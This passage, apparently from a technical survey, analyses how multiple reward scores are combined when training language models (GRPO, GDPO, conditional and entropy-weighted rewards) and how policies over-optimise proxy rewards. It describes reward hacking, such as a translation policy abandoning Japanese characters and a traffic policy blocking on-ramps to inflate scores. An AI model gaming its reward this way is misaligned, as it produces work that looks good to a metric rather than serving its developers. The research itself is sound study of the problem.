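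If helpfulness and creativity in the table had a correlation of −0.3, their covariance would be −0.048, and the numerator for helpfulness would be 0.04 − 0.048 = −0.008. The update would then slightly favour less helpful responses, even though helpfulness has a positive weight.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a severe case when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. One output was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

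When the team divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, accuracy rose to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. An LLM judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's translations.

Effective weights also change during training. *SAW* (2026) tracked two equally weighted rewards, correctness and format, while a policy learned to call software tools. Correctness scores almost stopped varying early on, while format scores kept varying, so format gained influence even though its assigned weight stayed the same. To know the effective weights, a developer has to measure the spread of each reward repeatedly, within groups, on the policy's own responses.

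The same problem arises with a different formula. In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that name the emotions in a video. The usual reward is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (how many of the right emotions the model names) and precision (how many of the named emotions are right). They prove that F1 gives more influence to whichever of the two has the larger standard deviation divided by its squared mean. If recall averages 0.5, precision averages 0.8 and their standard deviations are equal, recall has about 2.6 times as much influence. Nobody chose that ratio, though it may suit a developer who wants to improve the weaker of the two.

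### Normalising each score separately

In January 2026 a team at Nvidia proposed a change to GRPO that makes the effective weights more predictable. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalise each score within its group first, and then add the results:

advantage = sum over dimensions k of w_k × (score on k − group mean on k) / (group standard deviation on k)

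Finally, the Nvidia team normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more dimensions doesn't make the updates larger. Some of their runs failed to converge without this step. Apart from it, their method resembles Ichihara and colleagues'.

Liu and colleagues motivate the change with a small example. The policy writes two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 on two rewards, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages, before the batch step, are:

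| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

(These figures use the n − 1 version of the standard deviation.) GRPO gives the same update whether the better response wins on one reward or on both, whereas GDPO gives a win on both twice the weight of a win on one.

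A group of two responses is an extreme case because GRPO's normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Leaving out the standard deviation would also fix the example, but Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups doing so preserves far fewer distinctions than GDPO does.

They also claim that GDPO can give different advantages to responses that earn the same total in different ways. Their example has three responses, which earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. It doesn't work if the rewards have equal weights. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so they cancel out and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

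Within a single group, GDPO is a weighted sum in which each weight is divided by that dimension's spread. If two equally weighted rewards have the same spread, GDPO ranks the responses in the same order as GRPO. Unlike a sum with fixed weights, GDPO recalculates this division for every prompt.

### The Nvidia experiments

In the tool-calling experiment, one reward scored the format of the policy's output (0 or 1) and the other scored whether the policy called the right tools with the right inputs (−3 to 3). Liu and colleagues trained each of two small Qwen2.5 models five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%.

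GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy with the smaller model, but none of its outputs had the correct format. This is probably because prompts on which correctness varies by several points then dominate the batch, and prompts on which only the format varies have little effect.

The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

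| Policy | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three policies, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong responses than training with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten comparisons, equal in one and lower in four, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is true only for length.

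The effective weights may explain why length improved so reliably. If one of 16 responses is too long, GDPO gives it an advantage of −3.75 on length. In GRPO, if half the responses are correct and correctness is unrelated to length, length contributes only about −1.6 to that response's advantage. GDPO therefore continues to penalize rare violations heavily long after the policy has mostly learned the rule.

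The coding experiments rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed and for keeping its response within a length limit. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with similar numbers of overlong responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks.

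None of these comparisons shows whether GDPO helps because it adapts to each prompt or just because it gives the neglected reward more weight. GRPO with fixed weights that equalise the rewards' average spreads would be a useful control.

### Later tests

The rewards in most of these experiments came from programs, and many were either 0 or 1. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) tested the change on rewards closer to a reward model's scores. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, and language models scored each caption for correctness, coverage and writing quality.

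| Policy | Correctness and coverage | Usefulness for answering questions | Preference in head-to-head comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Scores summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Scores normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Summing the scores first made the policy worse than no training, but leaving out other parts of the team's recipe had similarly drastic effects. When the correctness score no longer required a caption to describe things a person could point to in the image, the three results fell to 39.2, 63.5 and −85.7. The recipe seems fragile, so some of the gap may come from one run going wrong.

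*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combined two rewards that need no answer key. One measures how many of the policy's other answers agree with this one, and the other measures how confident the policy was in its own text. Summing the rewards before normalising them gave confidence roughly ten times as much influence on the update as agreement. Normalising each reward separately corrected the balance, but the policy still broke down at around step 240. Adding a penalty on the tokens that were making its output too uniform prevented the breakdown. Both rewards can rise without the answers improving, even when they have equal influence.

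The other results mostly favour GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO was 2% more accurate than GRPO on average in answering questions about images. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on only one of two rewards, faithfulness to the request or general appeal, made the other worse. Training on both with GDPO improved both.

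*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a record of training runs on one or a few GPUs, contains a rare negative report on GDPO, a chapter in which Verma calls it an idea that failed. This is one engineer's experience, but most of the favourable results come from teams that had chosen GDPO for their own systems, and such teams have less reason to publish a failure.

### Noise that looks like quality

Equal influence is only desirable if the differences on every dimension are real. Suppose five answers all deserve a 1 for creativity, but the reward model mistakenly gives one of them a 2. The scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the answer with the mistaken score gets an advantage of 0.8 / 0.45, or about 1.8. Its advantage would be the same if the mistaken score were 1.01, as in GRPO with a single reward.

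Summing the scores first would often reduce the effect of the mistake. If the other dimensions' total had a standard deviation of 1 and was unrelated to creativity, the mistaken point would add only about 0.7 to that answer's advantage.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a run in which GRPO's normalisation scaled a tiny additional reward up to full-sized advantages, whatever coefficient the developer had given it. A theorem in *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. GDPO applies the same normalisation to each dimension, so one dimension with hardly any real variation can add noise to every update.

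Noise can also reverse an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each score as the true reward plus a random error. In a group of eight, if the errors vary as much as the true rewards, a response one standard deviation better than average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. If the variance of the errors is four times that of the true rewards, this happens about 30% of the time. A tutor's helpfulness scores could easily be that noisy if nearly all its answers are helpful, because the true rewards would vary little. In both cases, reversals are more common for responses closer to the average.

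Chen and colleagues reply that summing first can amplify noise too. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for detail and 4, 3, 2 and 1.1 for brevity. Their totals are 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, and GRPO turns the 0.1 difference into a large advantage for the fourth answer. Normalising the two scores separately makes them almost cancel out, so that no advantage is larger than about 0.04 before the batch step. This is a good argument against summing first when two qualities trade off closely, but it doesn't address the mistaken 2.

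Chen and colleagues also add a small constant to each standard deviation, so that a score that barely varies can't produce huge advantages. A tiny constant would barely change the advantage of the mistaken score of 2, but a constant of 0.5 would cut it from 1.8 to 0.84. It may therefore make sense to choose a constant close to the reward model's typical error.

Another remedy is to divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) applies this to a system that recommends products, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. Batch-wide scaling keeps the effect of one person's vote small, whereas scaling by group can give an item that one person in 40 named the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One run with scaling by group broke down after about 850 steps, but a later run with a length control trained normally,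 so the breakdown is a worst case. The study also found that a reward of 0 or 1 limits the problem, because in a group of eight its standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal. But turning a creativity score into a yes or no would lose most of what it measures.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the weight of rewards whose batch average is close to the maximum. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the batch average rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and γ controls the strength of the reduction. If helpfulness averages 4.8 and creativity averages 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, then with γ = 1 the factors are 0.04 and 0.4, so if the two started with equal weights, creativity now counts ten times as much. In mathematics, models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in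 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run for each setting.

This is similar to the last factor in the 2026 tutoring method, and it also depends on the reward model's scores being right on average. It helps with noise near the top of the scale but not with the mistaken 2, because creativity, with an average score of 1.2 out of 5, keeps 76% of its weight. A score that stays low because the reward model can't measure the quality would keep a large weight throughout training.

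*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts GDPO's batch step to account for correlations between dimensions, but it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. This changes the size of the update without changing the order of the responses.

The most direct protection against unreliable scores is to compare how much each dimension's scores vary within a group with the reward model's error on that dimension, measured on held-out labels. If the error is larger than the variation, the developer can leave that dimension out of the update for that group.

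### Counting an easy reward only after a harder one

Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights had little effect when one reward was much easier than the other. Within about 100 steps of the mathematics runs, the policy learned to keep its answers short, and correctness fell over the same period. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, they reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the share of overlong responses hardly changed until the weight was 0.25. Even a fairly small reward for short answers was apparently enough to make the policy learn to write them.

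They then let length count only if the answer was correct:

length reward = 1 if the response is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, the wrong answer earns 0, the long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. On AIME, this condition raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained policy's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses were overlong. With the condition, adjusting the weight on length also had a steadier effect. Verma similarly advises making the reward depend on correctness when a policy starts exploiting a sum of several rewards.

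A condition suits cases where one quality clearly comes first and the developer can measure it well, as in mathematics, where a program checks the answer. A threshold on a reward model's score is riskier. Suppose the reward adds creativity to correctness only if correctness is at least 4. An answer with scores of 3.9 for correctness and 5 for creativity earns 3.9, but with a correctness score of 4.0 it would earn 9, so an error of 0.1 would change the reward by 5.1 points. Phasing creativity in gradually between 3.5 and 4.5 would soften the jump. The policy must also be able to reach the threshold, because if no response passes it, the policy learns nothing about the second quality.

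Ye and colleagues counted the writing score only if a caption was between 0.5 and 2 times as long as a reference caption. With an upper limit of 3 and no lower limit, the policy wrote very short captions, apparently because this avoided mistakes, and its result for correctness and coverage was 39.4, compared with 52.0 under the original limits. Raising the upper limit to 3 while keeping the lower one improved that result to 54.0 but worsened the preference result from −19.0 to −62.7, so choosing the limits, like choosing weights, means trading one quality against another.

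### Switching between safety and helpfulness

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and used only one of their scores for each response:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15; otherwise, the helpfulness score

On an ordinary question, an answer that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.7. If its safety score were 0.1, the reward would be 0.1, however helpful the answer was. With a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score could offset the low safety score.

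The rule fits when the prompt shows which quality should determine the reward, and when a developer doesn't want to trade one quality for the other. Its weakness is that it ignores helpfulness on risky prompts. A flat refusal and a careful, useful answer get the same reward if they are equally safe, so training doesn't favor the useful answer.

Comparing scores from two models can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. On an ordinary question, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05. Subtracting a fixed penalty from every response that fails the safety threshold would prevent this.

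### Weighting rules by entropy

When a reward model scores many detailed rules, choosing each weight by hand is impractical. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights from the ratings alone. They had a language model rate responses from about 70,000 human comparisons on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings:

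H = −sum over ratings of p × log p

where p is the share of responses with that rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy predicted people's choices less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 over the ten rules, and −0.84 and −0.96 in the two datasets that made up the comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore use

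weight of a rule = exp(−H / 2) / sum of the same quantity over all rules

If 90% of responses get a 5 on one rule and the rest get a 1, the entropy of that rule's ratings is 0.33. If the ratings 1 to 5 are equally common on a second rule, their entropy is 1.61, so the first rule gets 1.9 times the weight of the second.

On RewardBench's safety questions, these weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five sets of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, the entropy weights reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. Li and colleagues tested the weights only on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether training with them would produce a safer policy.

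Li and colleagues' explanation is weaker than the results. They argue that high-entropy ratings resemble random guessing, and prove that a rule whose ratings don't favour the better response will get almost no weight in training. But the theorem concerns uninformative rules, which needn't have high entropy. A rule that rates every response 5 has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. The most informative rule would spread its ratings evenly and correctly over the scale, and it would get the smallest weight.

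Entropy weighting therefore suits rules that most responses either pass or fail. It also partly corrects the effective weights, since ratings with high entropy usually have a wide spread and would otherwise dominate the sum. It could do harm for creativity, because accurate creativity scores should vary a lot. A developer with held-out labels can measure each dimension's accuracy directly and doesn't need entropy as a substitute.

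### Conflicts that weights can't settle

Some conflicts come from the reward's design. The condition on length made the mathematics policy more accurate than before training while still shortening most of its answers, which means much of the earlier loss of accuracy was avoidable. But sometimes a policy can improve one quality only by giving up some of another. A fixed weight then sets the same exchange rate between the two qualities for every prompt. If two points of creativity are worth one point of accuracy, that rate applies both to a bedtime story and to instructions on how much medicine to take.

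A gate can change the weights for each prompt, but pupils who ask the same question may want different kinds of answer, in which case the right weights also depend on the pupil.

A weighted sum can also make a balanced answer impossible to choose. Suppose the policy can write three answers to a question:

| Answer | Accuracy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.8 |

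If accuracy has weight w and creativity has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 + 4w, B scores 5 − 4w and C always scores 2.8. Either A or B scores at least 3 for every w, so no choice of weights favours C, even if every pupil would prefer it. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would favour C, as would using their harmonic mean. The developer could also set a minimum for accuracy and maximise creativity once that minimum is met, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

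## What happens when a policy is optimised against the scores

Regardless of how a developer combines the scores, training steers the policy towards responses with a high total, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Early in a run, most of the gain in score usually reflects real improvement. Later, the policy produces responses unlike those used to test the reward model, and further gains may come mostly from the reward model's mistakes.

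### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves how much improvement a correlation measured before training can guarantee. The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained on, and the true reward is the quality the developer wants. The paper assumes that the two have a correlation of r on the starting policy's responses. The proxy can still be very wrong on responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

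One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a policy controls a few of the cars. The policy was rewarded for average speed as a proxy for short journeys, because the two go together when people drive. It learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely and average speed rose while the cars on the ramps stood still.

The theorem measures how far the policy has moved by the chi-squared divergence:

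χ² = average, over responses that the new policy writes, of (new probability / old probability) − 1

If the new policy drops half of the old responses and produces the rest twice as often, the ratio is 2 for every response that remains, and χ² is 1.

The proof is short. Put both rewards on a scale where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the starting policy's responses. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is

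remainder = proxy − r × true reward

and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most the square root of its variance times χ². For the remainder, this means

proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

which rearranges to

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The true reward is therefore certain to rise only if the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², because the proxy has a variance of 1. So the policy has to achieve more than √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible for that amount of change. The threshold is 71% of the maximum if r is 0.70, and 90% if r is 0.43.

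Best-of-n sampling illustrates how strict this limit is. If no two responses tie, χ² is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the scores are also normally distributed, the best of four responses scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which is 91% of the maximum of 1.13. The best of 16 scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is only 66% of the maximum of 2.69.

| Correlation | Share of maximum proxy gain needed | Largest n that guarantees improvement |
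|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 46% | 50 |
| 0.70 | 71% | 11 |
| 0.43 | 90% | 4 |

The true reward may well keep rising far beyond these values of n. If the proxy and the true reward together follow a bell-shaped distribution, the true gain is r times the proxy gain and never falls. The bound describes the worst case, in which the reward model's errors are concentrated in the responses it scores highest.

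A developer can't rely on the published correlations in the table alone to judge how reliable a score will be during training. HPC-RM's 0.70 and Edu-RM's 0.89 for creativity would probably be lower if measured on the policy's own answers to a single prompt, because those vary less in quality. A sample of 500 responses also contains almost none of the rare responses that training might make common, so a correlation measured on it can miss the errors that matter most.

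The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting how heavily the reward model influences the choice in best-of-n sampling, instead of searching through more candidates.

### Penalising rare responses

The theorem suggests replacing the usual KL penalty with one based on √χ². The two differ most on responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Suppose the starting policy produces a nonsensical answer once in a million responses, and the new policy produces it once in a hundred. That adds only 0.09 to the KL divergence, but about 100 to χ². If r is 0.70, the proxy would then have to rise by more than seven standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

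Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward:

| Policy | Median true reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Each result is the median of five runs. Having a penalty clearly matters, since training without one made the policy much worse than it was before training. The evidence that χ² works better than KL is much weaker, because the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The results also use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a developer wouldn't know, so both penalties would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

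### Training against the worst plausible reward

A later paper strengthens the guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and calculate how the policy would do under the least favourable one. On the same scale as before, their bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

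The new bound is zero when the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²) × χ²), the same threshold as the earlier bound. Above that threshold, it guarantees a larger true gain. If r is 0.70, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is at its maximum of 1, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of 0.41 and the new one guarantees 0.70. Since the new bound comes from the worst case itself, a developer who knows only r can't get a better one.

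The team trains the policy to maximise this bound. The developer has to choose r, and a lower value makes training more cautious. For their language model test, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward, the team tried several values and settled on 0.4. They also ran simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. Across the experiments, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the χ² penalty, but worst-case performance is what the team was training for. On the true reward, the team claims only that the policies remained competitive.

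A second version of the method is more relevant to score vectors. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The policy must do well under the least favourable weights that fit the correlation. A developer could use helpfulness, personalisation and creativity as the features without having to fix their relative weights. Liu and colleagues didn't try this version on the language model, where each reward was a single number.

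In the simulations, the policy did worse when tested on rewards with features missing from its training, while the general version's performance barely dropped. A tutor trained this way would probably have the same weakness. In the 2026 tutoring study, lesson plans became less feasible to teach. None of the three dimensions measured feasibility, so no choice of weights on them would have protected it.

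### Measuring where improvement stops

Finding out when over-optimisation sets in requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, which is expensive with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the workaround that most later studies use. They chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

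The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million responses. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

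Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could improve further before the decline. More training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Newer language models may need less data, but a creativity score trained on a few hundred labels could still be unreliable.

A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any sooner. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty can still have the large benefit shown in the table above, because a policy that keeps training can lose everything it gained. Gao and colleagues add that the penalty result may depend on the training settings.

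They also distinguish two causes of the gap between proxy and gold. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped random error, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of error)

When random errors in the proxy score have the same variance as true quality, half of the proxy gain is real. Such errors make the real gain smaller than the proxy gain, but they can't make the policy worse, however long training lasts. Random error alone could explain the tutoring study's results, since experts' creativity scores rose a little over half as much as Edu-RM's. If the gold score falls, there must be another cause, most likely that the policy has begun producing responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped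 helping.

Fresh labels should help with this second problem. If a developer stops k times to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, and each round behaves like the first, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it. The same formula predicts that retraining won't reduce the loss from random error.

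### What a gold model can stand in for

A gold model is a reasonable stand-in for a better judge of the same kind. It makes it practical to take thousands of measurements and compare training methods under identical conditions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates the gap between those preferences and the reward model.

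The gold reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, because it is built like the proxy model and may share its blind spots. If a policy exploits a shared blind spot, both scores rise and the exploit looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues give this similarity as a reason their results might not carry over to people. Their gold model also labelled every pair by its own score, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among human annotators.

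A gold model can also fail in the same way as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a run trained directly on their "true" reward because they found that a policy could exploit that model too with enough optimisation. Even perfect agreement with annotators wouldn't make the scores reliable if the annotators chose answers that only looked right. No gold model experiment can detect that problem, because it uses the labels as the truth.

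When a reward model has several scores, a single gold score might keep rising while personalisation falls, as long as helpfulness rises faster. A fair test would need a gold score for each dimension, and ideally some human ratings at the start, the peak and the end of the run.

### A limit for each score

Different scores can stop being useful at different points. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, an early and very small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of the quality and variety of the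 text.

In one study, training on either of two rewards alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward's value at that peak is called its proxy point. A surface fitted to predict the evaluation score from both rewards together peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points, so a developer can't find the limit for each reward by testing it alone.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to the correlation between the rewards. This is plausible because raising one also moves the other, but they studied only one pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation. They also predicted the highest point from the fitted surface, and none of the runs had reached it. Still, training with the joint limits worked better than with the separate ones, which supports the practical conclusion.

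Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward at its limit:

objective = −KL(policy, starting policy) + sum over rewards of weight × reward

During training, the algorithm raises a reward's weight when its average is below its limit and lowers the weight, even to negative values, when the average is above it. Suppose the limit for a tutor's creativity score is 4.0. At an average of 3.6, the algorithm would train the tutor to score higher, and if the average stayed at 4.3, it would eventually train the tutor to score lower. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights would keep rewarding creativity at both levels.

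This approach beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights over five runs per method, even though the team had spent ten runs tuning those weights. It also remained more stable when trained for three times as long. A version that set only a minimum for each reward did nearly as well. A version that maximised the rewards below a ceiling did worse, probably because its training was unstable.

The limits have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% lower made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a worse result. With limits 10% higher, the policy optimised the rewards past the point where they were useful.

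The main obstacle is that finding the limits takes a trusted measure of quality and several training runs. The team also tried searching for the limits during a single run twice as long as usual. This saved a lot of computation, but it still needed regular evaluations, and one search they show settled on limits that were good but not the best. The search would be harder with more than two scores, which they didn't test.

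*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It describes finding the limit from repeated runs scored by a gold model, then choosing the most cautious value. A tutoring team could set limits in a similar way by asking teachers to rate samples from several points in a trial run. These limits would probably apply only to similar prompts, since the average score depends on the prompts as well as the policy.

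### Attribute scores on unfamiliar prompts

SMORM, which learns from both preference pairs and attribute ratings, provides the most direct test of whether attribute scores make over-optimisation less likely. Zhang and colleagues trained its 2-billion-parameter version on Skywork's pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings. They then optimised a policy of the same size on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, using 20,000 prompts for PPO and 1,000 for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

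The comparison included only HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the preference pairs. The attribute ratings therefore added information about those responses but no new text, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

The gold scores moved as follows:

| Reward | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One score for quality, one for length | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Preference score with added training on text generation | Rose | Fell |
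| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | Rose steadily | Worse than the preference model alone |
| SMORM, preference score only | Rose strongly | Rose strongly |
| SMORM, preference and attribute scores averaged | Rose strongly | Rose strongly |

The third row shows the risk of adding a weak score to a strong one. An attribute model of this size trained on all of the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 55.8 on RewardBench, while one trained on 40,000 preference pairs scored 64.2. In best-of-n sampling, the attribute model's mistakes directly change which response wins. Over a long PPO run, the preference model's mistakes probably do more damage, so adding a second score helps even if it is less accurate. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the result shows that best-of-n sampling can be a misleading guide to how a score will perform in reinforcement learning.

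The last two rows matter more for the choice between one score and several. SMORM's preference score did about as well alone as it did averaged with the attribute scores. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the reward model on attribute ratings, rather than from including the attribute scores in the policy's reward. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that attribute scores force the policy to balance several qualities, so that it can't raise its reward by exploiting just one.

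At 7 billion parameters, neither the ordinary preference model nor the one with added text training showed clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still did better. Most of today's reward models start from much stronger language models, so SMORM's advantage may be smaller or larger for them.

### When several scores share a flaw

Several scores are harder to exploit than one if each makes different mistakes. An answer that fools the creativity score then still has to earn its helpfulness score honestly. If the errors all have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average of k scores has

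error variance = variance of one error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging three scores removes two thirds of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation ρ between the errors is 0.6, it removes only 27%, and averaging even a hundred scores would remove less than 40%.

Optimisation makes a shared error worse than this formula implies, because training rewards the policy for whatever raises the total. A polished style that raises every score also raises the average and the minimum. ArmoRM's scores had this kind of problem with verbosity until they were corrected for it.

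Research on ensembles, in which several reward models score the same quality, gives some idea of how often models share errors. Combining three models raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.2 to 65.2 in one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons and from 68.2 to 71.0 in another. SMORM's single model did better in both, at 71.0 and 72.8. When Liu and colleagues optimised a policy against an ensemble, the policy's true reward rose only slightly above its starting level.

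Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation by the policy but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The scores in most multi-dimensional reward models share both pretraining and fine-tuning, since a single network computes them from the same internal state. Their errors probably overlap even more than those of an ensemble's members, although the differences in their labels may offset some of this.

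Developers can also use an ensemble to detect unreliable scores. When two models disagree about an answer's creativity, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer can lower the reward to be safe. A difference between an answer's creativity and helpfulness scores doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because both may be right. To detect errors this way in every dimension, the developer would need several models for each one.

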